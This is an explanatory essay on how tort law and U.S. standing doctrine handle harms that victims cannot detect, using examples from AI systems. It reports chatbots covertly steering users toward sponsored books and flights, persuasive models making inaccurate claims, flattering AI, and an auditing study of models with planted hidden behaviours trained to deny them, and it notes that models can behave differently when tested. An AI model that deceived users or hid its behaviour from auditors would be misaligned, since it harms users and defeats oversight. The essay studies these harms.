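# Assigning legal responsibility for harms that victims cannot detect

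## What a claimant must prove and how hidden harm gets in the way

Tort law lets people recover money from whoever wrongfully harmed them. Typical cases involve car crashes, botched operations and defective products. In the United States it is mostly state law, and judges developed most of it case by case. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a primer for members of Congress, tort law has at least three purposes: compensating people for injuries, deterring conduct that might injure them, and punishing wrongdoers.

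Courts wait for a claimant, the person who sues (a plaintiff in American courts), to bring a case that identifies an injury, a defendant and how the defendant caused the injury. This works well enough for a car crash, where the injured driver knows at once that she is hurt and can usually see who hit her. Hidden harm is harder to bring to court because the person hurt does not notice it, cannot tell it from chance or cannot trace it to its source. A drug that slightly raises the rate of heart attacks can do hidden harm, and so can software that gives slightly worse advice to a million people. Courts and legislatures have developed several doctrines for such cases, but whether those doctrines can handle harm from advanced AI systems is a newer question. Answering it requires understanding what an ordinary claim involves.

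### The elements of negligence

Negligence is the standard claim for injuries caused by carelessness. In *Quiroz v. ALCOA*, the Arizona Supreme Court listed four things a claimant must prove: a duty to meet some standard of care, a breach of that standard, a causal connection between the breach and the injury, and actual damages. Lawyers usually count five because they split the causal connection in two.

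If a driver looks at a phone instead of the road and hits a cyclist, the cyclist must prove duty, breach, factual cause, proximate cause and damage to win a negligence claim. Duty is the obligation to take reasonable care. Motorists owe it to other people on the road, and doctors owe their patients the stricter standard of the medical profession. Breach is the failure to take that care, here by looking at the phone. Factual cause means that the injury would not have happened without the breach. If the cyclist swerved so late that even the most attentive driver would have hit her, the claim fails because the phone made no difference. Proximate cause means that the link between breach and injury is direct enough, a limit that courts set as a matter of policy. It usually requires that the defendant could reasonably have anticipated an injury of this sort. Damage is the loss itself, which must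 be of a kind that courts recognize, such as bodily injury or broken property. Courts are less willing to hear negligence claims for purely financial losses, such as lost revenue.

The vocabulary is not quite settled. In 2010 the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics whose summaries of the law many courts follow, adopted its Third Restatement of the law on physical and emotional harm. As Steenson (2023) describes it, the Institute kept the but-for test, replaced the term proximate cause with "scope of liability", and moved foreseeability out of duty and into breach. The last change could matter for new technology because judges decide whether a duty exists and can end a case on that ground, while juries usually decide breach. A developer who argues that nobody could have foreseen the failure may therefore have to make that argument to a jury.

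Some claims do not require proof of breach. Under strict products liability, a person hurt by a defective product can recover from its commercial seller without showing that the seller was careless. She must still prove the defect, the injury and both kinds of causation, so a claimant whose main difficulty is proving causation gains little. It is also unclear how far strict products liability applies to AI. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, point out that software has features of both a product and a service, and claims for harm from a service usually fall under negligence.

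### The burdens and the standard of proof

The claimant normally has to prove every element of the claim. The term "burden of proof" covers two duties. The burden of production is the duty to bring enough evidence for a judge or jury to consider a point. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince them, and whoever bears it loses if the evidence is evenly balanced.

The burden of persuasion can decide a case when the evidence is evenly balanced, as the U.S. Supreme Court's *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994) shows. Andrew Ondecko had mined coal for 31 years and claimed benefits for black lung disease. Michael Santoro had hurt his back and neck at work, learned within months that he had nerve cancer, and died soon after; his widow claimed that the work injury had disabled and killed him. In both cases the administrative judge found the evidence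 on disputed points equally strong on each side and awarded benefits, because the Department of Labor's "true doubt" rule gave ties to the claimant. The Supreme Court rejected the rule by six votes to three, holding that Congress had put the burden of persuasion on the party seeking the award. The evidence that had won both awards was therefore no longer enough, although nobody had found new evidence against either man.

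The standard of proof determines how convincing the evidence must be. In most American civil cases, it is a "preponderance of the evidence". *Burden of Proof*, an introductory legal text, explains this as showing that one's version of the facts is more likely than not. The claimant therefore needs a probability above 50%. English civil courts use the same standard. In the House of Lords' *In re B (Children)* (2008), a child-protection case, Lord Hoffmann said that the system is binary and "the only values are 0 and 1", so a judge may not find that something might have happened.

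A claimant who proves her case to a probability of 51% recovers her whole loss, and one who reaches 49% recovers nothing. This rule works well enough for deciding whether a traffic light was red, but it gives stranger results when the best evidence anyone will ever have is itself a probability, as is common with hidden harm.

### Class actions

Many injuries are too small to justify individual lawsuits. In a class action, one or more named claimants sue for themselves and for a larger group with the same complaint. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Class Action Lawsuits* (2024), the group can include people who do not know they have a claim when the suit begins. This makes the class action an obvious option when harm is hidden.

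A federal judge must first approve the class. It must have too many members to join individually (more than 40 is generally enough), and they must share questions of law or fact. The named claimants must have claims typical of the group's and be able to protect everyone's interests. If the class wants money, the shared questions must also outweigh the individual ones, and a class action must be better than the alternatives. Members then receive notice and can opt out. Those who stay in are generally bound by the result. Critics worry that the size of a class pushes defendants to settle weak claims, and that lawyers who work for a share of the proceeds may accept a settlement that pays them well but does little for the members.

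A class action over hidden harm still needs someone to notice the problem and come forward as the named claimant. The members must have suffered the same injury, and under the rule of standing, a federal court can award damages only to those with a concrete injury of their own. Some courts also require a reliable way to identify class members. A class action doesn't change the elements of the claim that must be proved.

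### Four ways harm can be hidden

Most injuries never reach a court. In *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, Felstiner, Abel and Sarat (1980) described three steps toward a dispute: naming (realizing one has been hurt), blaming (holding someone responsible) and claiming (asking that person for a remedy). They imagined a population living downwind of a nuclear test site. If 30% of the residents develop cancer but only 10% of residents know they are sick, two-thirds of the victims drop out before anyone considers fault. Kritzer later called this hurdle the "recognition barrier". Felstiner and colleagues thought most of the loss happens at these early stages, and suspected that cheaper courts and free lawyers mainly help people who already know they have a dispute. They offered a framework more than a measurement, and admitted that unnoticed injuries are awkward to count because asking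 people about their symptoms changes what they notice.

For legal purposes it helps to divide hidden harm a little differently, according to which part of the claim goes missing.

Sometimes the victim does not notice the injury. American cars burned leaded gasoline for decades, and lead damages the developing brain. In *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022) estimated that childhood lead exposure had lowered the IQ of people living in the United States in 2015 by an average of 2.6 points, and by 5.9 points for those born between 1966 and 1970. They started from blood tests on 11,616 young children between 1976 and 2016, used gasoline consumption to estimate lead levels for earlier years, and applied the IQ loss that previous research had linked to each level. The result is a modeled average because individual losses can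 hardly be measured. A woman who scores 100 has no way to learn that she would have scored 106 without the lead. She therefore cannot prove damage, and in practice she never thinks of suing.

In other cases the victim notices the injury but takes it for bad luck. More than 80 million people took the painkiller rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx, before the company withdrew it in September 2004 over heart attacks and strokes. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026) examined the records of British patients who had taken the drug and then had a first heart attack, stroke or heart failure. They were 74 on average, an age when people have heart attacks anyway, so neither patient nor doctor had much reason to suspect a painkiller. Reporting systems that rely on such suspicions are poor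 at catching common illnesses. The researchers concluded that routine analysis of medical records could have exposed the danger within two years of launch. The size of the risk is less certain. Comparing current users with past users gave an 18% higher risk, while comparing each patient's last few months with the same patient's earlier ones gave an 83% higher risk. Neither figure identifies which patients the drug hurt. A patient can prove the prescription and the heart attack, but she cannot prove factual cause, because she cannot show that she would have stayed well without the drug.

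A victim may also know what kind of product hurt her but not who made it. Doctors once prescribed the synthetic hormone diethylstilbestrol, or DES, to pregnant women, and some of their daughters developed cancer many years later. Numerous companies had made the drug, and by then few families could show whose pills the mother had taken. Here too the claim fails on factual cause, because a daughter who can prove that DES caused her cancer may still be unable to connect it to any one defendant. Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, identifies two features that courts have focused on when deciding whether other cases resemble DES: the makers sold an identical, generic product, and the injury appeared long after its use. She expects some AI harms to have a similar delay.

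Finally, the evidence of fault may lie in records that only the defendant holds, as it did with Vioxx. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, an article on industry ghostwriting in medicine, recounts how documents from litigation against Merck revealed that data had been manipulated to play down safety results in the drug's trials. The published paper on one trial left out the deaths of some participants. Its first author later said that Merck had written the initial draft and that he had gone with the cardiovascular data presented to him. A patient who read the medical journals carefully would have found little to complain of and would have lacked proof of breach. Discovery, the court process that requires each side to hand over relevant documents, can bring such records to light, but it ordinarily begins only after someone has sued, as people already had when the Merck documents came out.

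### The health-assistant example

Real cases tend to mix these problems and rarely have clean figures, so an invented case with fixed numbers makes the doctrines easier to compare. A developer is the company that builds an AI model, and a deployer is the one that uses it in a product or decision. Suppose a flawed health assistant running on such a model advises 1,000,000 patients, and the flaw raises the share who are hospitalized within a year from 4% to 5%. Then 50,000 patients are hospitalized, 10,000 of them because of the flaw, and nobody can tell which 10,000. Each admission costs the patient $100,000, so the flaw causes $1 billion in harm.

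Any one of the 50,000 patients can easily prove damage, because she has the bill and an illness behind it, so her loss is not purely financial. Breach is harder to prove, since the evidence is probably in the developer's test results or the deployer's logs. On factual cause, she can show only that the flaw accounts for 10,000 of the 50,000 admissions, which means a 20% chance that it caused hers. She needs more than 50%. Every other patient in the group has the same 20% chance, so if they sue one at a time on this evidence, they all lose and nobody pays any of the $1 billion.

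A class action does not solve the patients' problem. A class of all 50,000 hospitalized patients would include 40,000 who would have been hospitalized anyway, and no one can identify the other 10,000 to form a class of them alone. Most of the patients would probably never consult a lawyer, because people fall ill anyway and only someone with data on a great many patients could see the difference between a 4% and a 5% hospitalization rate.

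### Which doctrine relaxes which element

The doctrines that courts and legislatures have developed for hidden harm usually relax one part of the ordinary claim and leave most of it unchanged.

| Doctrine | What it relaxes | What the claimant can rely on instead |
|---|---|---|
| Disparate impact | Fault, including intent to discriminate | Statistics showing that a neutral practice disadvantages a legally protected group without sufficient justification |
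| Res ipsa loquitur ("the thing speaks for itself") | Breach | An inference of negligence from the kind of accident that happened |
| Toxic-tort causation | Factual cause | Studies comparing exposed people with similar unexposed people |
| Claims for risk, medical monitoring and lost chances | Damage, and sometimes factual cause | A raised risk, the cost of check-ups or a lost chance of recovery, treated as the loss |
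| Market-share liability | The link to a particular maker | Each maker's share of sales of the same product |
| Burden shifting | The claimant's burden of production or persuasion on a given point | The defendant's duty to produce evidence or disprove the point |

Standing and time limits are separate from the elements of a claim and determine whether a court will hear it at all. A person who learns of an injury many years late can lose on either before any of these doctrines applies. Public enforcement avoids some of the difficulty, because a regulator with the power to investigate can open a case before any of the 50,000 patients suspects anything.

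## Hidden harms from AI systems and how they have been detected

Families have sued chatbot companies over suicides, which are obvious without a study. But victims don't complain about harm they don't notice, so someone has to look for it. Researchers usually compare people who used an AI system with people who did not, pool many people's records, or examine the system itself.

Some of the evidence comes from real work, prices and pay. The rest comes from experiments in which researchers set up the situation. These can show that an AI system is able to mislead people without their noticing, but not how often commercial products do so.

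### Work and schoolwork

People can be badly wrong about how AI affects their own work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, each of which was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI tools. They expected the tools to cut their working time by 24%, and afterward they thought the tools had cut it by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI. Economists had predicted a 39% saving, and machine-learning researchers had predicted 38%.

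The slowdown finding is out of date. METR, the research organization behind the trial, ran a second one from August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers. The ten who returned from the original trial finished tasks in 18% less time with AI, though the margin of error ran from 38% less to 9% more (METR, 2026). The new recruits took 4% less time, again with a margin that included zero. METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger, because between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to risk having to do without AI, and AI probably helped most with those tasks.

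The 2025 trial is still good evidence that programmers can't tell whether AI slows them down, though no longer that AI does slow them down. When METR (2026) later surveyed people about AI's effect on their work, it said the most severe problem with surveys was that people have difficulty answering complex quantitative questions.

The coin flip revealed the slowdown because it created a comparable set of tasks done without AI. One programmer could in principle flip coins and time herself, but she would probably have too few tasks to detect the effect. Each participant contributed only about 15, and even all 246 together left a margin of error from 2% to 39%. The second trial suggests that once most people rely on a technology, few are willing to go without it, so the unexposed group that a claimant needs for comparison becomes harder to find.

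A high school math experiment found a similar gap between belief and result. Students who had practiced with unrestricted access to GPT-4 and then lost it earned grades 17% lower than students who had never had it, but they felt they had learned just as much, according to PsyPost. A tutoring version with safeguards avoided most of the decline. Comparing the groups on an exam without AI revealed the harm, which a student on her own could not have detected because she had no way to know what grade she would otherwise have earned.

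Both findings concern real work or real schooling, but neither harm would be easy to sue over. Lost working time is a purely financial loss, which courts are reluctant to compensate in negligence cases, and a student who has learned less algebra than she thinks has no documented expense to show a court.

### Prices and pay

Harm is easier to measure in dollars when an algorithm sets prices. In 2022 the grocery delivery company Instacart bought Eversight, whose AI software runs pricing experiments. Instacart told retailers on its website that "End shoppers are not aware that they're in an experiment" and described the price changes as negligible for any one shopper.

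*Same Cart Different Price* (Groundwork Collaborative, 2025) describes a September 2025 test of whether Instacart showed shoppers different prices for the same items. Groundwork, a think tank, ran the test with Consumer Reports and the media organization More Perfect Union. Volunteers put the same 18 to 20 items from the same store into their Instacart carts at the same time and took screenshots. The researchers could use data from 193 of the 437 people who submitted prices. About 74% of the items had more than one price. At one Safeway in Washington, D.C., a dozen eggs cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59, $4.69 or $4.79, depending on the shopper. Totals for identical baskets varied by about 7% on average. The researchers checked whether age, race, gender, income or previous use of Instacart explained the differences and found no meaningful link.

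Instacart replied that the tests were short and random, used no personal data and involved only ten retailers that already charged markups. It also said most customers saw the standard price. Fortune (2025) reported that the company ended the program in December, after the findings came out.

The screenshots are strong evidence that shoppers saw different prices, but weaker evidence of how much anyone lost. Groundwork Collaborative's figure of $1,200 a year applies the 7% difference to everything a household of four spends on groceries. A family would lose that much only if it got prices near the top of the range almost every time. If the tests were as random and brief as Instacart says, high and low prices would partly cancel out. The volunteers also stopped before paying. Even a shopper who agrees to pay $4.79 for eggs may not have suffered a legal injury.

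No shopper could have discovered the pattern from her own cart, which shows only one price per item. Two friends might have found a difference, but only if they had a reason to compare prices for the same item. The researchers needed dozens of people shopping at the same time to show that the differences were routine.

Uber drivers in Britain suspected that they were losing money but couldn't check. Uber used to keep a fixed share of each fare, at first 20% and later 25%. In early 2023 it introduced dynamic pricing in London, under which the passenger's fare and the driver's pay vary independently. The app didn't show drivers what passengers had paid, and Uber barred drivers from asking.

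British data protection law lets people demand a copy of the data a company holds about them. For *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) worked with Worker Info Exchange, a nonprofit that made such requests for Uber drivers. The researchers pooled the records of 258 drivers and more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. In the year after dynamic pricing began, Uber's median share of fares rose, and on some trips it reached 50%. Most drivers earned less per hour and spent more time waiting unpaid for the next job.

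An Uber spokesman responded to earlier press reports that the company took a high share of fares by saying that its share had been stable for many years. The drivers were volunteers, and the researchers compared pay before and after the change without a control group, so factors other than the change may have contributed to the fall in hourly pay. Uber's share of a given fare is more certain because it can be calculated from the fare and the driver's pay.

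A single Uber driver could have requested his own file, but he would have received some 40 to 45 disorganized tables from the company's internal systems, which would not have shown whether other drivers were losing out too. Derek Mobley, who is suing the software company Workday over rejected job applications, likewise could see only his own rejections. In the United States, claimants often have to wait for discovery to get records of how other people were treated.

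### Advice that serves someone else

A chatbot can also cost its users money by recommending what its operator wants to sell. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested whether people notice. They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a catalog of about 5,500, and secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. An uninfluenced reader would therefore choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

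| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any bias |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | not given here |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 22.3% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them and hide it | 40.7% | 14.6% |

A fourth group used a chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally, and 26.8% of them chose a sponsored one. The persuasion therefore came mostly from what the chatbot wrote. Much of it consisted of making the other books less appealing. Conversations were most likely to end in a sponsored choice when the chatbot added caveats to those books or described them flatly. A fifth group received a warning and saw a "Sponsored" label on the promoted books, and 55.5% still chose one. That is a little below 61.2%, but the difference could be due to chance.

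The control group can be used to estimate how many choices the steering caused. About 41 in 100 people using the chatbot that hid its purpose chose a sponsored book. If 22 of those 100 would have done so anyway, as in the search group, the steering accounts for 45% of the sponsored choices. If the right comparison is the 20% expected by chance, it accounts for 51%. Both estimates assume that the steering put nobody off a sponsored book. Under the more-likely-than-not standard, a claimant would lose on the first comparison and win on the second, even though the difference between them is well within the experiment's margin of error. For the chatbot that promoted books openly, steering accounts for 63% of the sponsored choices even when compared with the search group, which is the less favorable comparison for a claimant. Concealment made the steering less effective, but also harder to notice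 and prove.

Proving damage would be a problem too. Participants could give up their book for $1, and those whom a chatbot had steered kept theirs about as often as everyone else. When the researchers revealed what they had done, the share who kept their books fell by only about five percentage points. A court might reasonably ask what these people had lost. The loss is clearer when the sponsored product costs more. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) follows up an earlier test in which most of 23 leading models, after a gentle nudge from the operator, recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. That test measured only recommendations, and no traveler bought a ticket.

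Biased AI assistance can also change what people believe. Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University and her colleagues gave people biased autocomplete suggestions as they wrote about issues such as the death penalty and genetically modified organisms. The writers' views moved toward the AI's position, and The Transmitter reported that most of them called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced". Telling them about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not undo the effect.

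Warnings may work better when they give people a reason to distrust the source, such as partisan bias. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment with 2,144 Americans in which some participants read that ChatGPT's training data favored sources from the party they opposed. The chatbot was then less successful at changing their minds about economic policy.

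The largest experiments on AI persuasion involved 76,977 British adults. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had participants discuss a political issue with one of 19 models and compared their opinions with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The conversations moved opinions by an average of 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. In one experiment, 36% to 42% of the immediate effect remained a month later.

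The most persuasive setups were also less accurate. They shifted opinions by an estimated 15.9 points and made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. A person in such a conversation probably hears six or seven inaccurate claims and can't easily tell which ones they are.

Even if she checked them all, she would have trouble proving that they had changed her mind. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but did not become significantly more persuasive. They suspect that models persuade people mostly through the amount of information they give, and that the errors are a byproduct. It is also unclear how much of this happens outside experiments, since the participants were paid and few people may choose to argue about policy with a chatbot for nine minutes.

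These persuasion results all come from the laboratory, and each depended on a comparison that no participant could have made alone. Customer satisfaction ratings would be a poor substitute for such comparisons. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated a flattering AI's answers about 9% higher in quality than a less flattering AI's, even though the flattery risked worsening their judgment and behavior. A company that relied only on ratings could conclude that the harmful version was the better product.

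### Examining the model

An investigator with access to the model can look for a flaw directly, without waiting for data on the people who used it. This is called auditing, and it is difficult even when the auditor knows that a flaw exists.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 test models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as deferring to users too readily or being secretly loyal to a particular country. They also trained the models not to admit to the behavior. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could submit ten guesses after each attempt. It found the behavior in 35.5% of attempts when it could only chat with the model, and in 58% with the best additional tool. That tool used another AI model to write many different openings for a text, which the test model continued outside the usual chat format.

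Success depended heavily on how the researchers created the flaw. The best tool worked in more than 80% of attempts on models that learned the behavior from documents describing it. Its advantage largely disappeared on models that learned the behavior from example conversations and then received the stronger training against confessing. Tools that examine a model's internal workings helped in some easier cases but did worse overall than the best tools that examine only the model's output.

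These flaws were planted in a laboratory. The investigating agent also ran on a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, so a stronger auditor might do better. Even so, an audit that finds nothing is weak evidence that a model has no hidden flaw. An ordinary user is in a worse position than the agent was in its chat-only attempts, because the agent could write the model's background instructions and knew from the start that something was wrong.

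### Running the model again

Someone who has kept an AI model and a user's conversation can rerun the model on that conversation with one thing changed and see what happens. Other hidden harms do not offer this kind of evidence. For example, nobody can test whether a woman whose mother was prescribed DES would still have developed cancer without the drug.

Suppose a travel chatbot recommends an expensive flight, and the customer suspects that the operator instructed it to. An investigator can replay the conversation with and without the operator's instructions. Because a chatbot's answers to the same question can vary at random, the investigator has to run both versions many times and compare how often the expensive flight comes up. If it appears in 80 of 100 runs with the instructions and 10 of 100 without them, the instructions very probably caused the difference.

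*Just Ask for a Table* used this method to look for things a user could say to avoid sponsored recommendations, with 100 trials per experiment for each of twelve models. The most effective request reduced the rate of sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average across ten open-source models, and to zero across two models from OpenAI. A customer could run a test like that herself, but for a lawsuit she would need to compare the model's answers with and without the operator's instructions, which she cannot remove and normally cannot see.

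Reruns could also change the odds in the health-assistant example, where there was only a 20% chance that the flaw caused any given one of the 50,000 patients' hospitalizations. Suppose the deployer kept every conversation, and investigators replay them through both the flawed model and a repaired version and find that the flaw changed the advice for only 100,000 patients. If those patients were otherwise as healthy as the rest, about 4,000 of them (the usual 4%) would have been hospitalized anyway. The 10,000 extra admissions must also be among them, since the flaw couldn't hurt anyone whose advice it didn't change. The flaw therefore caused 10,000 of the 14,000 admissions in this group, or 71%.

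Each of those 14,000 patients now has a better than even chance of having been hurt by the flaw, although still nobody can say which 10,000 were. The other 36,000 hospitalized patients have no claim. That chance is above 50% whenever the flaw changed the advice for fewer than 250,000 people. In practice the groups would be less distinct, because the repaired model might sometimes have given the same bad advice.

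A rerun with a repaired model shows what advice the patient would have received, but not whether she would have followed it or whether following it would have kept her well. She still needs medical evidence for the rest of the causal chain. The two sides could also disagree about whether the repaired model should be the next version the company released or the same version with one instruction removed.

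The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes their behavior in tests a weaker guide to what they do for actual users.

The main practical obstacle is getting access to what a faithful rerun requires: the exact version of the model, the operator's instructions, the earlier conversation and any documents the model looked up. The developer and deployer hold nearly all of this. Companies often replace models and may not keep old conversations, and a patient who doesn't suspect anything has no reason to ask them to preserve either.

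## Standing and time limits for people who do not know they were hurt

A claimant with good evidence of a hidden flaw can still lose before a judge considers that evidence. Federal courts hear only people who have standing, and nearly every claim has a deadline. Both rules cause little trouble for someone who knows she was hurt, when and by whom.

### The three parts of standing

Article III of the U.S. Constitution limits federal courts to "Cases" and "Controversies", and the Supreme Court reads this as a limit on who may sue. A claimant must show an injury that is concrete, personal to her, and either actual or imminent. She must also show that the defendant likely caused it (traceability) and that a court order would likely remedy it (redressability). Plausible allegations are enough when she files suit, but she needs evidence later in the case.

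People with hidden injuries can lack standing because they cannot show that they were injured, that the defendant caused the injury, or that a court could redress it. A woman who lost a few IQ points to leaded gasoline cannot show that she was injured. A job applicant who knows that an employer rejected him may be unable to trace the rejection to a flaw in the screening software. Redress is usually simple to show when the claimant wants money for a past loss, but harder when she wants an injunction, a court order telling the defendant to do or stop doing something. An order against the developer of a flawed medical model would not help a patient much if her local hospitals could keep using their existing copies.

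### TransUnion v. Ramirez

The leading case on injury is the Supreme Court's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021). TransUnion, one of the three big American credit reporting agencies, sold businesses an extra service that checked customers' names against a Treasury Department list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. The service compared only first and last names, so it flagged thousands of law-abiding people as a "potential match".

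In February 2011 Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a Nissan Maxima, but the salesman refused because Ramirez was on a "terrorist list", so his wife bought the car instead. When Ramirez asked TransUnion for his credit file, the copy it sent him left out the terrorist-list alert, which TransUnion mentioned only in a separate letter. He sued on behalf of the 8,185 people who had received a similar letter over about seven months. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires agencies to take reasonable steps to keep files accurate, and it lets consumers collect $100 to $1,000 for a willful violation without proving any loss. The jury awarded each class member $984.22 under that provision and $6,353.08 in punitive damages, for a total of more than $60 million, which an appeals court cut to about $40 million.

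Both sides agreed that during those seven months TransUnion had sent potential creditors the reports of only 1,853 class members. By five votes to four, the Supreme Court held that these people had standing to sue over the inaccurate files. Telling a business that someone may be a terrorist resembles defamation, which courts have long recognized as a harm. The other 6,332 had no standing. Justice Kavanaugh, writing for the majority, compared their files to a defamatory letter that the writer leaves in her desk drawer. On two further claims about the confusing mailings, only Ramirez had standing, because he had offered no evidence that anyone else had even opened them.

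The 6,332 also argued that the alerts had put them at risk, because TransUnion might have sent their reports to a creditor at any time. The majority answered that an imminent and substantial risk of future harm can support an injunction but cannot, on its own, support damages. In Kavanaugh's example, a woman who drives home a quarter mile ahead of a reckless driver has nothing to sue over if she arrives safely. The majority left open whether distress at learning of a risk could count as an injury.

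The 6,332 had a better argument. The claim covered 46 months, but the two sides' agreement about whose reports had gone to creditors covered only seven of them. Reports on many of the 6,332 had probably gone out in the other 39. The majority called this argument serious but found the inference too weak, and said the lawyers could have contacted the people concerned. Some arithmetic makes the inference look stronger. If the alerts were in the files throughout and TransUnion sent out reports at the same rate as in the seven months, about three-quarters of the 6,332 would have had a report reach a creditor. At half that rate, about half would have. Even that could be too high, because some people rarely borrow and because the class members had all requested their files during the seven months, which people often do when they plan to borrow. TransUnion's own records could presumably have settled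 the matter.

Justice Thomas wrote the main dissent, which Justices Breyer, Sotomayor and Kagan joined. He argued that for most of American history a person could sue over the violation of a right that belonged to her personally, even if she had lost nothing by it. The Court introduced the "injury in fact" test only in 1970. He also pointed out that TransUnion had sent alerts on nearly 25% of the class in seven months, and asked what percentage would be enough if that was not. Kagan added in her own dissent that it is not speculative to expect a company that sells credit reports to sell one. She would have let Congress's decision to allow a suit stand as long as Congress could reasonably have thought the suit would compensate or prevent harm.

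### Being unaware and being unharmed

One remark in the majority opinion seems to rule out hidden harm altogether. Kavanaugh noted that there was no evidence the 6,332 class members even knew about the alerts. If they won, he wrote, "many of them would first learn that they were 'injured'" when a check arrived.

The remark comes from the discussion of risk, so it is narrower than it sounds. A risk that a person never learns of cannot frighten her, and if it comes to nothing, it has not hurt her in any other way. The 1,853 had standing because the harm had already happened, and the Supreme Court did not require them to know about it. Ramirez had presented no evidence about the experiences of anyone in the class but himself, and some of the 1,853 may never have learned why a lender turned them down.

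A person can be injured without knowing it. A shopper who pays $4.79 for eggs that others get for $3.99 loses 80 cents whether or not she finds out, and lost money is one of the plainest concrete injuries. The amount hardly matters. *Standing and Probabilistic Injury*, an article in the *Michigan Law Review*, cites an appeals court's view that an "identifiable trifle" is enough. Whether the higher price was illegal is a separate question.

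Harm that is neither financial nor physical is less certain to give a victim standing. It has to resemble a harm that courts have traditionally accepted as grounds for suing. In *Popa v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected a website visitor's claim over "session-replay" software, which records what people do on a site. Her harm was not "remotely similar" to any traditional one, according to Mealey's *9th Circuit Affirms Dismissal Of Session-Replay Suit For Lack Of Concrete Injury* (2025). Someone whose political views have shifted after a misleading conversation with a chatbot could run into the same problem. Fraud is the obvious comparison, but a fraud claim normally requires a loss in addition to a false statement made knowingly.

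### Secret conduct and other people's decisions

Sometimes a claimant cannot even show that she was subjected to the conduct she is suing over. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA*, the Supreme Court (2013) considered a 2008 law that gave the government broader power to intercept the communications of foreigners abroad. Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups sued on the day it was enacted. They said they regularly spoke with likely targets, but they could not prove that the government had intercepted those conversations, because the surveillance was secret.

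The claimants lost five to four. The majority held that a future injury must be "certainly impending", and that theirs depended on five guesses: that the government would target their contacts, that it would use this law instead of another, that a special surveillance court would approve, that the interception would succeed, and that it would pick up the claimants' own conversations. Because they could only guess which law the government would use, they also could not show that any injury was traceable to this one. Some claimants had paid for costly precautions, such as traveling abroad to talk in person, but a person cannot create standing by spending money to avoid a harm that isn't imminent.

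At the hearing, someone suggested that the government could tell the judge in private whether it was intercepting the claimants' communications. The majority rejected this, partly because a terrorist could then find out whether he was under surveillance by filing a lawsuit. It also pointed out that the burden of proving standing was on the claimants.

Breyer (2013), dissenting in *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA*, argued that the interception was not "speculative" but about as likely as most things that common sense predicts. Later events supported his view. *Privacy Standing* (Schwartz, 2024) recounts that a little over three months after the decision, newspapers began publishing Edward Snowden's leaked documents, which showed widespread surveillance under the same law. Schwartz contrasts *Clapper* with a 2021 case against Sweden, in which the European Court of Human Rights let a challenge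 to secret surveillance go ahead. If the claimant had been required to prove that the agencies were interested in its messages, it would have found this almost impossible.

An AI company's customers are in a somewhat better position than the *Clapper* claimants. The company may have trade secrets, but it can't usually plead national security, and its logs can be used to identify the people a practice affected. *Standing and Probabilistic Injury* argues that *Clapper* should matter only where nobody can readily find out whether the claimants were exposed. On that reading, a customer who plausibly alleges that a chatbot steered her should be able to pursue her claim far enough to see the logs. A judge who applied the "certainly impending" test to every uncertain claim might dismiss hers before she saw them.

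The Supreme Court's *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) concerned harm allegedly caused through a third party. Two states and five social media users claimed that federal officials had pressured platforms into suppressing posts about COVID-19 and elections. They sought an injunction against dozens of officials and agencies. The lower court had treated the officials, the platforms and the users each as a single group. The Supreme Court rejected that approach by six votes to three, holding that a claimant had to show that a particular official had pressured a particular platform about a particular topic before that platform suppressed her posts on it.

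Jill Hines, a health activist, came closest, but Facebook had begun restricting her posts before most of its contacts with the officials. The pressure had also largely eased by the time she sued in 2022. Redress was also a problem because the platforms were not defendants and could keep enforcing their policies whatever the court ordered the government to do.

AI products often involve a similar chain, from the developer to the deployer to a doctor or loan officer who makes the final decision. If a patient sues the developer after her doctor relied on its model, the developer will probably argue that the doctor used independent judgment. She has one advantage over Hines if she seeks damages, because damages depend on what has already happened, while *Murthy* required predicting what platforms would do next. Good records can show which advice the doctor saw and when.

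### The argument over who decides

The majority in *TransUnion* defended its rule on separation-of-powers grounds. Suppose a factory in Maine pollutes its neighbor's land. The neighbor can sue, but a stranger in Hawaii can't, even if Congress passes a law allowing it. Otherwise Congress could give every American a right to clean air and let them sue any company that pollutes anywhere for $100. Private lawyers, whom voters cannot remove, would then decide how strictly to enforce federal law. The Court thought that decision belongs to the executive branch.

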